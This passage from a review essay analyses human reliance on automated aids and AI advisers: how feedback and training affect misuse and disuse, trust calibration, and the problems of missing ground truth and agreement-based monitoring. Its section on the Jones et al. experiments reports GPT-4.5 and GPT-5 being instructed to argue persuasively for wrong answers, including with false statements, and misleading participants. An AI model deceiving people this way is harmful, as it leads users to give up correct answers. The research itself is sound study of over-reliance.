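| Training removes the same share of disuse with or without feedback | 44% | 15% | 29%, worse than addition |
| Training removes the same number of points with or without feedback | 58% | 29% | 29%, equal to addition |
| Operators must first judge the machine better and then act on that judgement | 75% | 46% | 29%, better by 17 points |
| Training does nothing without feedback | 84% | 55% | 29%, better by 26 points |

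The third row comes closest to the theory of Beck and his co-authors, in which appraisal and intent are separate steps. Suppose that operators choose the machine only if they judge it to be better and then act on that judgement. Suppose also that feedback changes only the share who judge correctly, and training changes only the share of those people who act on their judgement. The share who choose the machine is then the product of these two shares. It was 16% with neither treatment, 45% with feedback and 71% with both, so training multiplied it by 71/45, or about 1.6. If training has the same effect without feedback, it raises 16% to 0.16 × 0.71/0.45 = 25%, which leaves 75% relying on themselves.

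On this account, training is no more effective at its own step when people also receive feedback, but it produces a larger gain because more people are in a position to benefit from it. Multiplying 45% by 1.6 adds 26 points, while multiplying 16% by 1.6 adds 9. We would therefore expect two treatments that each fix a different step to have a combined effect larger than the sum of their separate effects, and the result needs no further explanation.

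If training alone left well under 58% relying on themselves, that would be evidence against the theory, at least in this simple form. Many people would have changed their choice without learning whether they or the machine was more accurate. Perhaps they already suspected that the machine was better and needed only permission to act on that suspicion, or perhaps they guessed what the researchers wanted and went along with it.

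Whether training and feedback reinforce each other is also harder to establish than whether training helps at all. The 26-point difference between 55% and 29% would be statistically significant with about 26 people per group. An extra benefit of 17 points beyond the sum of the separate effects depends on four rates, each with its own margin of error, so an experiment would need about 210 people per group, or 840 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 30 per group, the standard error would be about 16 points, nearly as large as the extra benefit. The practical case for adding training to feedback is therefore stronger than the case that the two reinforce each other.

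### How many of the choices were intent errors

More than half of the participants who received only feedback still chose to rely on themselves rather than the automation, against the figures they had seen. These choices were not necessarily all intent errors, because Beck and colleagues count only choices that people make knowingly, and some participants may not have believed the figures.

The two-step model limits how many people could have made intent errors after feedback alone. If everyone who received feedback judged correctly that the machine was better, then all 55% who still chose themselves made intent errors. If training eliminated intent errors completely, then the 29% who chose themselves after both treatments had all misjudged who was better. Just as many would have misjudged after feedback alone, leaving 26% who made intent errors. Under the model, intent errors could therefore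 account for anywhere from about half to all of the disuse that remained after feedback.

People who see the figures may still misjudge the machine because they doubt the figures are true. A participant who remembers making only a few mistakes but reads that they made 40 may suspect that the experimenter invented the number. If they still believe that they did better than the machine, they have made an appraisal error.

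Others may accept the figures but expect to improve. Suppose a participant made 30 errors on the first 100 slides and 10 on the second 100, while the machine made 10 on each hundred. The machine has the better total, with 20 errors to the participant's 40. But the two were equally accurate over the second half, and if the participant is still improving, they may well do better than the machine on the next ten slides. Choosing themselves could then be the right decision. This reasoning works only if the trials that count are still to come, and in the aid-after version of the soldier-detection task they are already over.

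A third kind of participant believes the figures and expects the machine to do better, but keeps control anyway. In the earlier payoff example, this costs them 50 cents on average. That is an error if they wanted to earn as much as possible, but not if being in charge was worth more than 50 cents to them.

### Asking for estimates before the choice

Asking participants for both error counts just before the choice, as suggested earlier, would separate some of these cases. To separate the rest, researchers would also ask how many of the ten paid trials the participant and the machine are each likely to get right. For a participant who goes on to rely on themselves, the answers would point to an explanation:

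| Counts the participant gives | Forecast for the paid trials | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Own errors equal to or below the machine's | Self at least as good | Doubts or has forgotten the figures |
| Machine made fewer errors | Self at least as good | Expects to improve, or misunderstands which trials count |
| Machine made fewer errors | Machine better | Intent error, or a preference for staying in control |

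If 55 of 100 participants who received feedback chose to rely on themselves, their answers might show that 15 doubted the figures, 10 expected to improve and 30 expected the machine to do better. Only those 30 could have made an intent error, so scenario training should mainly help them. The 15 who doubted the figures need more convincing evidence about the machine, such as a record they can check against their memory of particular slides.

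The questions have to come before the choice because people may adjust their beliefs afterwards to justify it. Experience with an aid can also change their beliefs. In the first experiment of *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants decided whether pairs of faces matched, with a facial recognition system as an aid. Those with favourable beliefs about the system's capabilities gained more from using it, but the researchers asked about these beliefs only at the end of the task. The beliefs could therefore have been either a cause of successful use or a result of it. The researchers acknowledged that doing the task or using the system might have influenced the answers, and addressed the problem in a second experiment.

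However, asking for estimates can change the choice itself. In one of Sieck and Arkes's experiments, people who had to enter their own accuracy from memory went on to use the equation more. Researchers could check for this by asking only half of the participants for estimates and comparing the two halves' choices. Some participants may also type in 40 and 20 because they have just seen those numbers, without believing them. A small payment for an accurate forecast would give them a reason to report what they expect.

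The wish for control may also affect the estimates. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment in which 116 people played a game with AI partners and earned a bonus for each dish they delivered. They preferred partners whose behaviour they could control to ones whose settings they could not see. They also judged the controllable partners more effective, even with objective performance held constant. If people in a detection task likewise overrate whichever option leaves them in charge, their answers to the questions will show an appraisal error. Because that error comes from a preference, showing them the figures again may not remove it.

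### What people will pay to stay in control

Researchers could also tell the cases apart by asking participants who have chosen to rely on themselves how large a bonus they would need to switch to the machine. Someone who expects to earn $4.00 from their own answers and $4.50 from the machine's, and who would switch only for a bonus of at least 30 cents, values relying on themselves at 80 cents. Someone who expects to earn $4.50 either way and asks for the same bonus values it at only 30 cents. Because both ask for the same bonus, researchers would also need their earnings forecasts to tell which of them cares more about control.

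Raising the reward for correct answers would be simpler. If each one earned $5 instead of 50 cents, using a machine that gets one more right out of ten would earn a participant $5 more. Someone who values control at 80 cents should then switch to it. Someone who doubts the figures and expects to outperform the machine should be even more determined to rely on themselves. So if higher rewards cut disuse sharply, most of it was probably due to a modest preference for control. If they do not, participants may doubt the machine, or may prefer relying on themselves too strongly for a few dollars to change their minds.

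Recent work on AI agents also suggests that people will give up some performance to stay in charge. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people negotiated with the help of an AI that acted either as an adviser or as a delegate that made proposals on their behalf. The delegate produced the largest gains, but only 19% of participants preferred it, while 44% preferred the adviser. Those who preferred the adviser said they wanted to stay in control. Laziness cannot explain their preference, because delegating would also have saved them effort.

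But people who preferred the adviser may have doubted that the delegate would do better. The researchers acknowledge that revealing the AI's performance could in principle resolve uncertainty about what it can do. The Army group did reveal how its machines had performed, and most participants in the feedback-only condition still chose to rely on themselves. Together, the results make it more likely that people value control for its own sake, though neither experiment rules out doubts about the machine's ability as the explanation.

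The negotiation experiment also makes it hard to treat control as a matter of personal taste, because when one person refused to delegate, the other players received worse offers. Similarly, when a soldier overrules a more accurate detector, comrades may be harmed by a missed target. By contrast, a student in the laboratory who gives up 50 cents to stay in charge harms nobody else and may be making a sensible trade. When others depend on the result, accuracy is the better standard, and an operator who knowingly accepts more errors to keep control is making an intent error in the full sense.

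### A machine that makes no mistakes

Cornelius used a machine that was always right, so misuse could not occur. Any participant who received its advice and still answered wrongly must have gone against the advice or failed to take it in.

In six conditions, participants made simulated firing decisions with or without the machine's advice and could earn zero, three or six credit points for correct decisions. Cornelius expected the points to affect performance, but they had no significant effect in any of the analyses. This result does not support the prediction by Dzindolet and colleagues that higher rewards would reduce disuse. The test was weak, however, because six points may have meant little to the participants and, as noted earlier, a reward offered during a task may encourage effort instead of reliance.

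The thesis interprets the response times using the distinction between fast, automatic System 1 thinking and slow, deliberate System 2 thinking. When people with the machine's advice were right, they answered faster than people without it, which would fit with accepting the advice without much thought. Their wrong answers were slower than those of people without the advice. They may have recognised that the advice was probably right and decided against it, which would make these intent errors.

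The same pattern could appear even if nobody spent longer thinking. Suppose that people without the machine make ten quick errors that take one second each and ten slow ones that take three seconds each, for an average of two seconds. With the machine, people who are not thinking hard copy its advice, which prevents all of the quick errors. The advice also prevents half of the slow errors, leaving five that take three seconds each. The average time for an error rises from two seconds to three only because the quick errors are gone.

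Honest disagreement could also explain the longer times. A participant who is convinced they saw an enemy may hesitate when the machine advises otherwise, then rely on what they saw. If they did not know that the machine was never wrong, or did not believe it, this is an appraisal error. Researchers could distinguish it from an intent error by asking participants, before some of their answers, how likely the machine was to be right on that trial. A participant who answers 100% and then goes against the advice has either made a slip or knowingly chosen the worse option.

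### Competition with the machine

The 2009 experiment by Beck, McKinney and colleagues gives better evidence about motive because it varied whether the alternative to the machine was the operator or another person. Operators showed more disuse and less misuse when they were the alternative themselves. A general reluctance to use machines cannot explain this difference, because it should have affected both groups.

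It is harder to rule out that operators doubted the figures. Operators told that they made 40 errors probably remember doing better than that, while those told that a stranger made 40 have no memory to compare the number with. Operators considering their own errors may therefore have discounted them more than the other group discounted the stranger's, and a difference that looks like competitiveness could come partly from overconfidence. Asking both groups to estimate the human's errors before they chose would show how much.

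The researchers call the motive the John Henry effect, which implies a machine rival, but their comparison does not establish that the rival has to be a machine. People might favour their own answers just as strongly over another person's, out of duty or a liking for control. Testing this would require another group, who choose between their own answers and another person's with the same error counts. If people preferred their own answers more strongly over a machine's than over a person's, that would show that a machine rival strengthens the preference. In the researchers' 2002 experiments, disuse of automated aids was greater than disuse of human ones, which points in that direction, but those participants may simply have judged machine errors more harshly.

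Research on AI teammates suggests why people might dislike a rival's superiority in itself. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), which analysed the preferences of 287 US residents, people favoured AI partners that deferred to them, let them contribute meaningfully, and complemented their actions without dominating. The researchers found signs of inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes or contributions, and concluded that an AI partner's capabilities should be comparable to the person's own.

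If operators in detection tasks feel the same way, favourable feedback about a machine could have two opposing effects, because it would show them both that the machine is the better choice and that they have little to add. The Army group's procedure maximises the second effect, since an operator who chooses the machine gives up all influence over the result. *Human-AI Collaboration* recommends dividing the labour so that people keep some autonomy, for example by delegating particular tasks. In a detection task, operators could hand over only the slides they were least confident about. Researchers could then see whether people who refuse to give up the whole batch would give up part of it, and whether scenario training still makes a difference when they have that option.

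## What feedback does to trust and over-reliance

Someone who dislikes being outperformed by a machine may accept that it is more accurate and still not want to use it. Feedback can therefore change an operator's estimate of a machine's accuracy without changing how much they trust or rely on it.

*Trust in Automation* separates belief, trust and reliance using a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An estimate that a machine is right 90% of the time is a belief. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the machine will help when the outcome is uncertain and the operator has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour. Operators may trust a machine but not use it because they have no time to switch it on, or because doing so takes more effort than it saves.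 They may also use a machine they distrust because they have too much else to do.

Experiments have found that these outcomes can change separately. In the small experiment by Sarter and Lu, the kind of feedback affected estimates of reliability but not trust ratings. In the experiment mentioned earlier, in which 80 students judged products from the length of vertical bars, feedback after every decision made the students follow the alarm system more but did not significantly change their trust ratings.

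In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on AI advice and argue that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on that advice appropriately. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) note that it is still unclear how closely US Army aircrew's self-reported trust in automation matches their actual use of it.

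Trust can fall even as accuracy rises. Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation* describes an experiment in which automation started at 50% reliability and improved over 300 trials. Participants' trust kept falling, even after the automation reached 100% reliability. One suggested explanation is that people who start with a poor aid soon stop considering its advice, and so don't notice when it improves. The researchers also gave participants no direct feedback on performance. In a second experiment, where the automation started at 70% reliability, trust rose.

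Feedback could show such people that the aid has improved, but a running total may reflect the change too slowly. If reliability rises steadily from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, the final total shows the aid was right on 75% of trials, although it was right on about 96% of the last 50. An operator who is right 85% of the time would wrongly rely on themselves if they saw only the total. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, a 2025 paper by Holland and Neyedli, studies feedback's effects when the automation's reliability changes as people use it.

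### Trust minus self-confidence

Lee and Moray proposed in 1994 that operators use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in their own manual control. This resembles perceived utility, but it compares two attitudes instead of two estimates of ability. Operators in Lee and Moray's simulated plant also rarely changed modes, so a simple version of the rule needs some reluctance to switch. If *T* is trust, *S* is self-confidence and *b* is that reluctance, an operator working by hand switches to the automation when

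*T* − *S* > *b*

Suppose an operator rates their trust at 6 out of 10 and their self-confidence at 8, and *b* is 1. Feedback that raises trust to 8 makes the two ratings equal, but the operator does not switch to the automation. If the feedback also lowers self-confidence to 6, trust exceeds self-confidence by 2, which is more than *b*, and the operator switches. If it instead raises both original ratings by two points, the operator trusts the machine more than before but is no closer to using it.

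*The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* cites a small body of research that supports the rule. The combination of trust and self-confidence seemed to affect whether people chose to switch automation on, but the automation's accuracy and the difficulty of the task did not. Biswas and colleagues likewise found that trust and self-confidence both predicted whether people delegated to an AI.

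The experiment with vertical bars supports only the half of the rule about trust. Students who trusted the alarm more after training were later more inclined to pass a product when the alarm indicated it was sound (a correlation of 0.31). Their confidence in their unaided judgement had no detectable relation to how much they followed the alarm. However, with 80 students, the test would miss a true correlation of 0.2 more than half the time.

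Self-confidence is also harder to measure when a machine is helping. Among students with the more accurate alarm, those who received feedback rated their confidence in their decisions at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for those who received none. By Lee and Moray's rule, higher self-confidence should make people use the alarm less, yet the students who received feedback used it more. They were rating decisions they had made with the alarm's help, so some of their confidence was probably confidence in the alarm. To apply the rule, researchers would have to ask people how well they think they would do alone.

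### Explaining why the machine makes mistakes

Raising trust in a machine is a good way to reduce disuse if the machine is trustworthy. In the third of their 2003 studies, Dzindolet and colleagues found that telling participants why the aid might err protected their trust in it. But the explanation also raised their reliance on the aid, whether it performed better or worse than they did.

An operator who knows that a contrast detector can mistake a shadow for a soldier can more easily forgive a false alarm, because it no longer suggests that the device is broken. But the operator doesn't learn from this explanation how often the detector makes that mistake, or whether they would do better themselves.

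*Trust in Automation* defines calibration as the match between trust and what a machine can do, and resolution as how much trust differs between more and less capable machines. An explanation that raises trust in every machine by the same amount may improve calibration for a good machine, but it leaves resolution unchanged.

These invented figures show how this would affect performance. Operators are right 80% of the time, the better aid 90% and the worse aid 60%. At first, one operator in five relies on the aid, whichever aid they have.

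| Treatment | Rely on the better aid | Rely on the worse aid | Average accuracy, with equal numbers using each aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 79% |
| Explanation that raises trust in both aids | 50% | 50% | 77.5% |
| Feedback that reveals which is better | 60% | 10% | 82% |

An experiment that used only the better aid would make both treatments look successful, because disuse would fall from 80% to 50% with the explanation and to 40% with the feedback. It would miss the rise in misuse from 20% to 50% that the explanation causes with the worse aid. In this example, relying on the worse aid lowers accuracy by 20 points and relying on the better aid raises it by 10, so the explanation does more good than harm only if better aids outnumber worse ones by more than two to one.

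An explanation could improve resolution if it helped operators recognise particular errors. Someone who knows about the shadows could overrule the detector on slides where a shadow looks like a person and accept its answer elsewhere. This works only if operators can decide slide by slide.

### Copying without comparing

Operators can also misuse a machine without judging whether it deserves their trust, if automation bias leads them to skip the comparison. The Army group's evidence comes from the aid-first experiment in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, where the misuse score exceeded the disuse score whether the detector was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate.

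By the simplified model introduced earlier, the overall scores of 0.27 for misuse and 0.13 for disuse mean that participants copied the detector on 14% of slides (0.27 − 0.13) and made errors on about 15% of the slides they judged for themselves (0.13/0.86). If those figures held for all three detectors, the same amount of copying would have had different effects:

| Detector's accuracy | Errors if participants ignore it | Errors if they copy it on 14% of slides | Errors if they always copy it |
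|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15% | 14% | 10% |
| 75% | 15% | 17% | 25% |
| 60% | 15% | 19% | 40% |

So the participants copied the best detector too little and the other two too much.

Participants knew how accurate their detector was, but not how accurate they were themselves. Anyone comparing the detector's accuracy with their own should still have copied a 90% accurate detector more than a 60% accurate one. Participants apparently didn't, which is the best reason to suspect that they copied out of habit. But only about 23 people used each detector, so a moderate difference in copying could have gone unnoticed.

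*Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* (1994) gives more direct evidence of the shortcut because it recorded how much people checked. When an automated system expressed more confidence in its diagnosis, people examined less information before deciding and were more likely to accept the diagnosis, even if it was wrong. They were not copying the system blindly, however, and seem to have used its confidence to judge when they could stop checking.

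Feedback might break the habit of copying the aid by drawing attention to a copied error. But if the aid is 90% accurate, someone who copies it will learn that they were right nine times out of ten, so feedback will mostly reward copying. Their score will also measure the aid's accuracy rather than their own ability, so they won't find out if they could have managed 95% alone.

Operators who copy the aid's answers therefore need to do some trials without it, or to record their own answer before seeing the aid's, so that feedback can show their own accuracy separately. An experiment could test whether this reduces misuse by varying both the order of the answers and the presence of feedback, and scoring every group in the same way. If feedback reduces copying of wrong answers only when people have answered first, it probably works by correcting how they compare their own accuracy with the aid's,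 rather than by breaking a habit of copying.

### A chart of past performance

Requiring people to answer first does not by itself make them good at judging advice. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people which of two meals would better keep a diabetic person's blood sugar stable. On each of 20 questions, participants answered alone, then saw the AI's choice and could change their answer. They then received one of six kinds of support and could change it again. Eighteen people received each kind:

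- a written explanation of the AI's choice;
- a picture with the foods labelled;
- confidence levels for the AI and the participant;
- a request to rate both confidence levels themselves;
- questions to make them reflect on the choice;
- a chart comparing how the AI and the participant had done on past questions.

Participants in all six groups saw the AI's choice before they received any further support, and the figures here cover their responses at that stage. The AI was right on 77.5% of questions and participants working alone on 64.6%. They disagreed on 684 of 2,160 questions. Participants switched to the AI's answer in 42% of the disagreements in which it was right and 46% of those in which it was wrong, so they were no better than chance at deciding which advice to follow. They gave up 94 right answers for wrong ones and kept 281 wrong answers when the AI had the right one. Their accuracy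 rose to only 67.5%, 10 points below the AI's.

A chart of past performance should help people see that the AI is better overall, but it cannot show them which of its suggestions are wrong. Chen and colleagues report that people who saw the chart became slightly worse at judging when to follow the AI, though the change was not statistically significant, and they still tended to follow wrong advice. Confidence levels, which can vary between questions, produced a statistically significant improvement.

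The results for the chart are also hard to interpret because the paper reports them inconsistently. The abstract describes the chart's effect on accuracy as significant, but the analysis gives a p-value of 0.092, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The table and the text both report a fall in trust in the chart group, but they disagree on its size. The table shows a significant fall, from 5.1 to 4.3, whereas the text attributes that fall to the group that answered reflective questions and reports a smaller, non-significant one for the chart group.

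A larger anomaly is how often people changed their answers. The chart group changed 46% of theirs after seeing the AI's choice but before seeing the chart for that question, compared with between 7% and 18% in the other groups. Charts on earlier questions may already have changed the group's behaviour, in which case comparing answers just before and after each chart would miss much of the effect. But participants as a whole disagreed with the AI on only 32% of questions, so switching to its answer is unlikely to explain so many changes, and the data may contain a mistake. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that showing past performance increases reliance on wrong advice.

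Even if feedback did increase over-reliance, people might still be better off. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By this definition, anything that makes people follow an imperfect AI more often will probably increase over-reliance. If the chart had led participants to switch in 80% of all disagreements, they would have given up about 162 right answers instead of 94, but corrected about 385 wrong ones instead of 200. Their accuracy would have risen by a further 5 points, so this would not be misuse in the rational-choice sense.

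### Testing with a worse machine

In the experiment with vertical bars, one alarm was more accurate than the students and the other less accurate. The researchers measured sensitivity, the ability to tell faulty products from sound ones. For someone with no bias towards either answer, and with equal numbers of each product, the average scores correspond to these percentages of correct decisions:

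| Alarm | Alarm alone | Students alone | Students with the alarm, no feedback | Students with the alarm and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 90% | 81% | 84% | 89% |
| Less accurate | 70% | 81% | 79% | 79% |

Feedback removed most of the loss from relying too little on the better alarm, but none of the loss from relying too much on the worse one. If the experiment had tested only the better alarm, its results would have suggested that feedback teaches people how much to rely on a machine. But the effect of feedback on how much students followed the alarm did not differ significantly between the two alarms, so feedback may partly have increased reliance in general. One result counts against this explanation, because students with the worse alarm did no worse with feedback than without it.

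The worse alarm might still have been useful to the students. If its errors were independent of theirs, a statistically ideal combination of their judgements and the alarm would have a sensitivity of √(1.79² + 1.05²), or about 2.08, which corresponds to 85% correct. Students went wrong by giving the alarm too much weight, or by following it on the wrong products. Feedback that only made them use it less would, at best, have returned them to their unaided accuracy of 81%.

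These results strengthen the case for testing any remedy for disuse with both a better and a worse machine, and for reporting reliance and accuracy for each. Another useful test would use a machine that starts out better and becomes worse, as a detector might if the terrain or season changed. The groups also have to be large enough to reveal harm. If a remedy raised misuse from 20% to 35% of operators, an experiment with 20 people per group would miss the increase about four times in five. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 135 people per group.

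## When the correct answer comes late or never

All of these tests depend on ground truth, the correct answers against which researchers score the operator and the aid. Researchers in a laboratory know these answers in advance, but in ordinary work the answers often arrive late, cover only some decisions, or never arrive.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of advice that is hard to check. People who act on financial or dietary advice may wait a long time to learn whether it was good. A job application can fail for many reasons besides poor advice, so its outcome is weak evidence about the adviser. Some historical and political questions never get a decisive answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. In that case nobody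 can count errors, and it is unclear what misuse and disuse would mean, since both depend on which option gives better results.

### Records with missing or late answers

The operator's decisions often determine which correct answers become known. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) mentions college admissions, where nobody can observe how a rejected applicant would have done.

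Lending has the same problem. Suppose a loan officer and an automated aid both predict whether each of 100 applicants would repay a loan. The officer approves 50 and rejects 50. The lender follows the officer's decisions, so it finds out only whether the approved applicants repay.

| Applicants | Officer right | Aid right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 approved, outcome known | 40 (80%) | 38 (76%) |
| 50 rejected, outcome unknown | 30 (60%) | 42 (84%) |
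| All 100 | 70 (70%) | 80 (80%) |

The officer is ahead by 4 points on the known outcomes, although the aid is better by 10 points overall. An officer who trusts this record will make an appraisal error, and a longer record of the same kind will only make them more confident in it. The lender could correct the record by lending to a random sample of rejected applicants. But 30 of the 50 rejected applicants would default, so the lender should expect to lose money on six of every ten of these loans, and it would need far more than ten to settle the comparison.

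Late answers are not necessarily biased in this way, but they leave operators without a record of the aid's performance when they most need one. If answers take three months, an operator who makes 20 judgements a week will have made about 260 before learning whether the first was right. By then the developer may have replaced the aid with a new version, and the record will cover only the old one.

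Delay also makes it harder to work out which decision caused a bad result. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied 26 people who each played six rounds of a naval battle game. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send on the attack, and another how many to keep for defence. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, then saw a final score. The timing of the defence affected scores most. Sending defenders late and gradually worked best, but the defence adviser recommended sending them immediately and together. After a bad round, many players changed their defence little and delayed their attacks instead.

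Players who correct the wrong decision may also blame the wrong adviser. But the experiment had no group with immediate feedback, and a running score was on screen throughout, so it cannot show how much of the confusion the delay caused. Players might have struggled just as much even without the delay, because a single score reflected a dozen or so decisions.

### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

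Jones and colleagues tested what happens when people get no feedback. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed the model to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible and allowed it to make false statements. They told the students only that the adviser might not always be correct.

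In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. It agreed with the student's original answer in two of the four. The fifth conversation, in both experiments, was about a question the student had been very unsure about. The adviser always disagreed with the student's answer to it, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched to the adviser's answer. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in Experiment 1 but not in Experiment 2, which had 128 students.

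Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. This time, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Experiment 4 recruited US adults online, gave feedback to all of them, and used GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5.

| Experiment | Feedback | Switched after an always-right record | After a half-right record | After an always-wrong record |
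|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unsure of the answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, unsure of the answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, confident and correct | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3, confident and correct | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4, confident, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference. The gap between 38% and 48% in Experiment 3 could easily be due to chance, so it is not evidence that people prefer bad advice. With feedback, people clearly distinguished good advisers from bad ones. Because Experiment 3 assigned feedback at random, it is much better evidence of feedback's effect than a comparison of the first two experiments, which took place at different times.

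Everyone who switched in Experiment 3, including the 67%, gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Feedback reduced the share misled by the bad adviser from 48% to 21%, but raised the share misled by the good one from 38% to 67%. Averaged over the two advisers, about 43% were misled without feedback and 44% with it. This doesn't mean that feedback was useless, because an adviser that has been right four times out of four will usually be worth following, and the researchers had arranged for this one to be wrong on the fifth question. Feedback had also shown these students that they could be confidently wrong. They had originally missed two of the four earlier questions, so the adviser's record was better than their own.

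The 61% switching rate in Experiment 1 does not necessarily show a failure to learn from feedback, even though the adviser had been wrong four times in a row and these students had rated it only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, because they were so unsure of their own answers. Four trials are also a short record. Someone who expected the adviser to be right 90% of the time, and gave this belief the weight of ten trials, would still put its accuracy at 64% after four errors. That could be a good enough reason to prefer its answer to a near-guess. People who update more slowly would be even readier to switch.

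Students who received no feedback noticed some of the false advice. In the earlier conversations of Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. But rejecting several false answers did not make them warier of the adviser on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer without being confident enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

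A one-line hint led far fewer people to give up a correct answer than a conversation in which the adviser could argue for its answer. In Experiment 3, some students saw only a message with the adviser's answer. With feedback, 25% of them switched after four correct hints and 6% after four wrong ones. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%, so here too the adviser's record mattered only with feedback.

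In Experiment 4, some of the advisers were other participants, who received the same instructions as the AI. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. A good record helped the AI but made no significant difference for humans, whose success rates on the last question were 51% after an always-right record and 45% after a half-right one. The AI may have done better because it argued better, rather than because people trust machines more. Human advisers made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the correct answer, compared with 5% for the AI.

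The experiments probably exaggerate how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, since few assistants are instructed to defend a wrong answer. Participants earned nothing for being right, and conversations in Experiment 1 averaged little more than a minute. But five conversations in one session may give too little time for habits of reliance to form. The researchers also tested only immediate feedback against no feedback. To find out how much feedback people need, they could reveal one answer in four, or hold back all four until just before the last question.

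### Agreement in place of accuracy

People who don't know the correct answers can still see how often a machine agrees with them. Lu and Yin tested whether people treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. They asked 301 people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Most people felt confident about the first 20 cases but not about the last ten.

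One experiment compared three models without giving anyone feedback. Each model was right on 14 of the first 20 cases, but one matched the majority's answer on 40% of them, another on 70% and the third on 100%. The models made identical predictions on the last ten cases. People followed a model more on those ten if it had agreed with them more on the first 20, whether its advice was right or wrong. They also thought that model was more accurate.

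The model that always agreed with the majority made the same six mistakes as the majority. The model that agreed least was right on those six cases but wrong on six others that most people got right. People therefore relied least on the model whose advice could have corrected the most mistakes.

Agreement can be good evidence when the operator's and the aid's errors are independent. If the operator is right with probability *p* and the aid with probability *q*, they will agree on a two-option task with probability

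*A* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

An operator who knows *p* can work out the aid's accuracy from how often they agree:

*q* = (*A* − 1 + *p*) / (2*p* − 1)

For example, an operator who is right 80% of the time and agrees with the aid on 74% of cases can infer that the aid is right 90% of the time. The method fails if the operator overrates their own accuracy, or if the errors are not independent. Suppose that the operator and the aid are both right 80% of the time:

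| Where the aid's errors fall | Agreement | Accuracy the operator would infer |
|---|---|---|
| On the same cases as the operator's | 100% | Perfect |
| Independently of the operator's | 68% | 80% |
| Never on the same cases as the operator's | 60% | 67% |

If operators don't learn the correct answer and judge an aid by how often it agrees with them, an aid that makes the same errors they do will seem perfect, even though it can never correct those errors. The aid that seems worst will be the one that disagrees with them most often, even though it is right whenever they are wrong.

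A single accuracy figure can weaken this reliance on agreement. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Those told 80% then relied on the model more, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a significant overall effect on their reliance. Cumulative feedback therefore seems useful even when operators cannot learn which individual answers were right.

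Organisations also check AI systems by how often they agree with people. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that comparing the AI's results with radiologists' reports was a fairly common way to monitor it. Ten of the interviewees were not monitoring their AI, largely because many of their projects were at an early stage. If a radiologist misses a tumour that the AI finds, such a comparison will count the AI as wrong unless someone investigates further. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) recommends that outside experts confirm human diagnoses, or that hospitals follow up patients, before anyone uses those diagnoses to judge or train a model.

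Using a panel of experts doesn't solve the problem if the panel includes the AI being tested. A commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises a study of AI software for reading X-rays of cats and dogs. The study took the majority opinion as the correct answer and included the AI's output in the vote, so that output was partly judged against itself.

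### Test items with known answers

A better substitute is to mix items with known answers into ordinary work. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection* (2020) describes how airport security does this. Software inserts an image of a fictional weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices it. This reveals missed threats, which would otherwise seldom be discovered. However, building up a record this way is slow. If one bag in 50 contained a test image, a screener would have to examine 10,000 bags to complete 200 tests.

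Testing people on a separate set of items is faster, but they may behave differently in the test. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares how two groups of radiologists judged the same 758 exams, one in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and the other in a reader study, where half the exams showed cancer. Neither group had help from AI.

| Setting | Cancers missed | Healthy exams flagged |
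|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | 36% | 4% |
| Reader study | 16% | 33% |

Radiologists given feedback from the reader study would have concluded that their main problem was false alarms, when in screening it was missed cancers. An operator using such feedback to decide when to rely on an aid could easily make the wrong choice.

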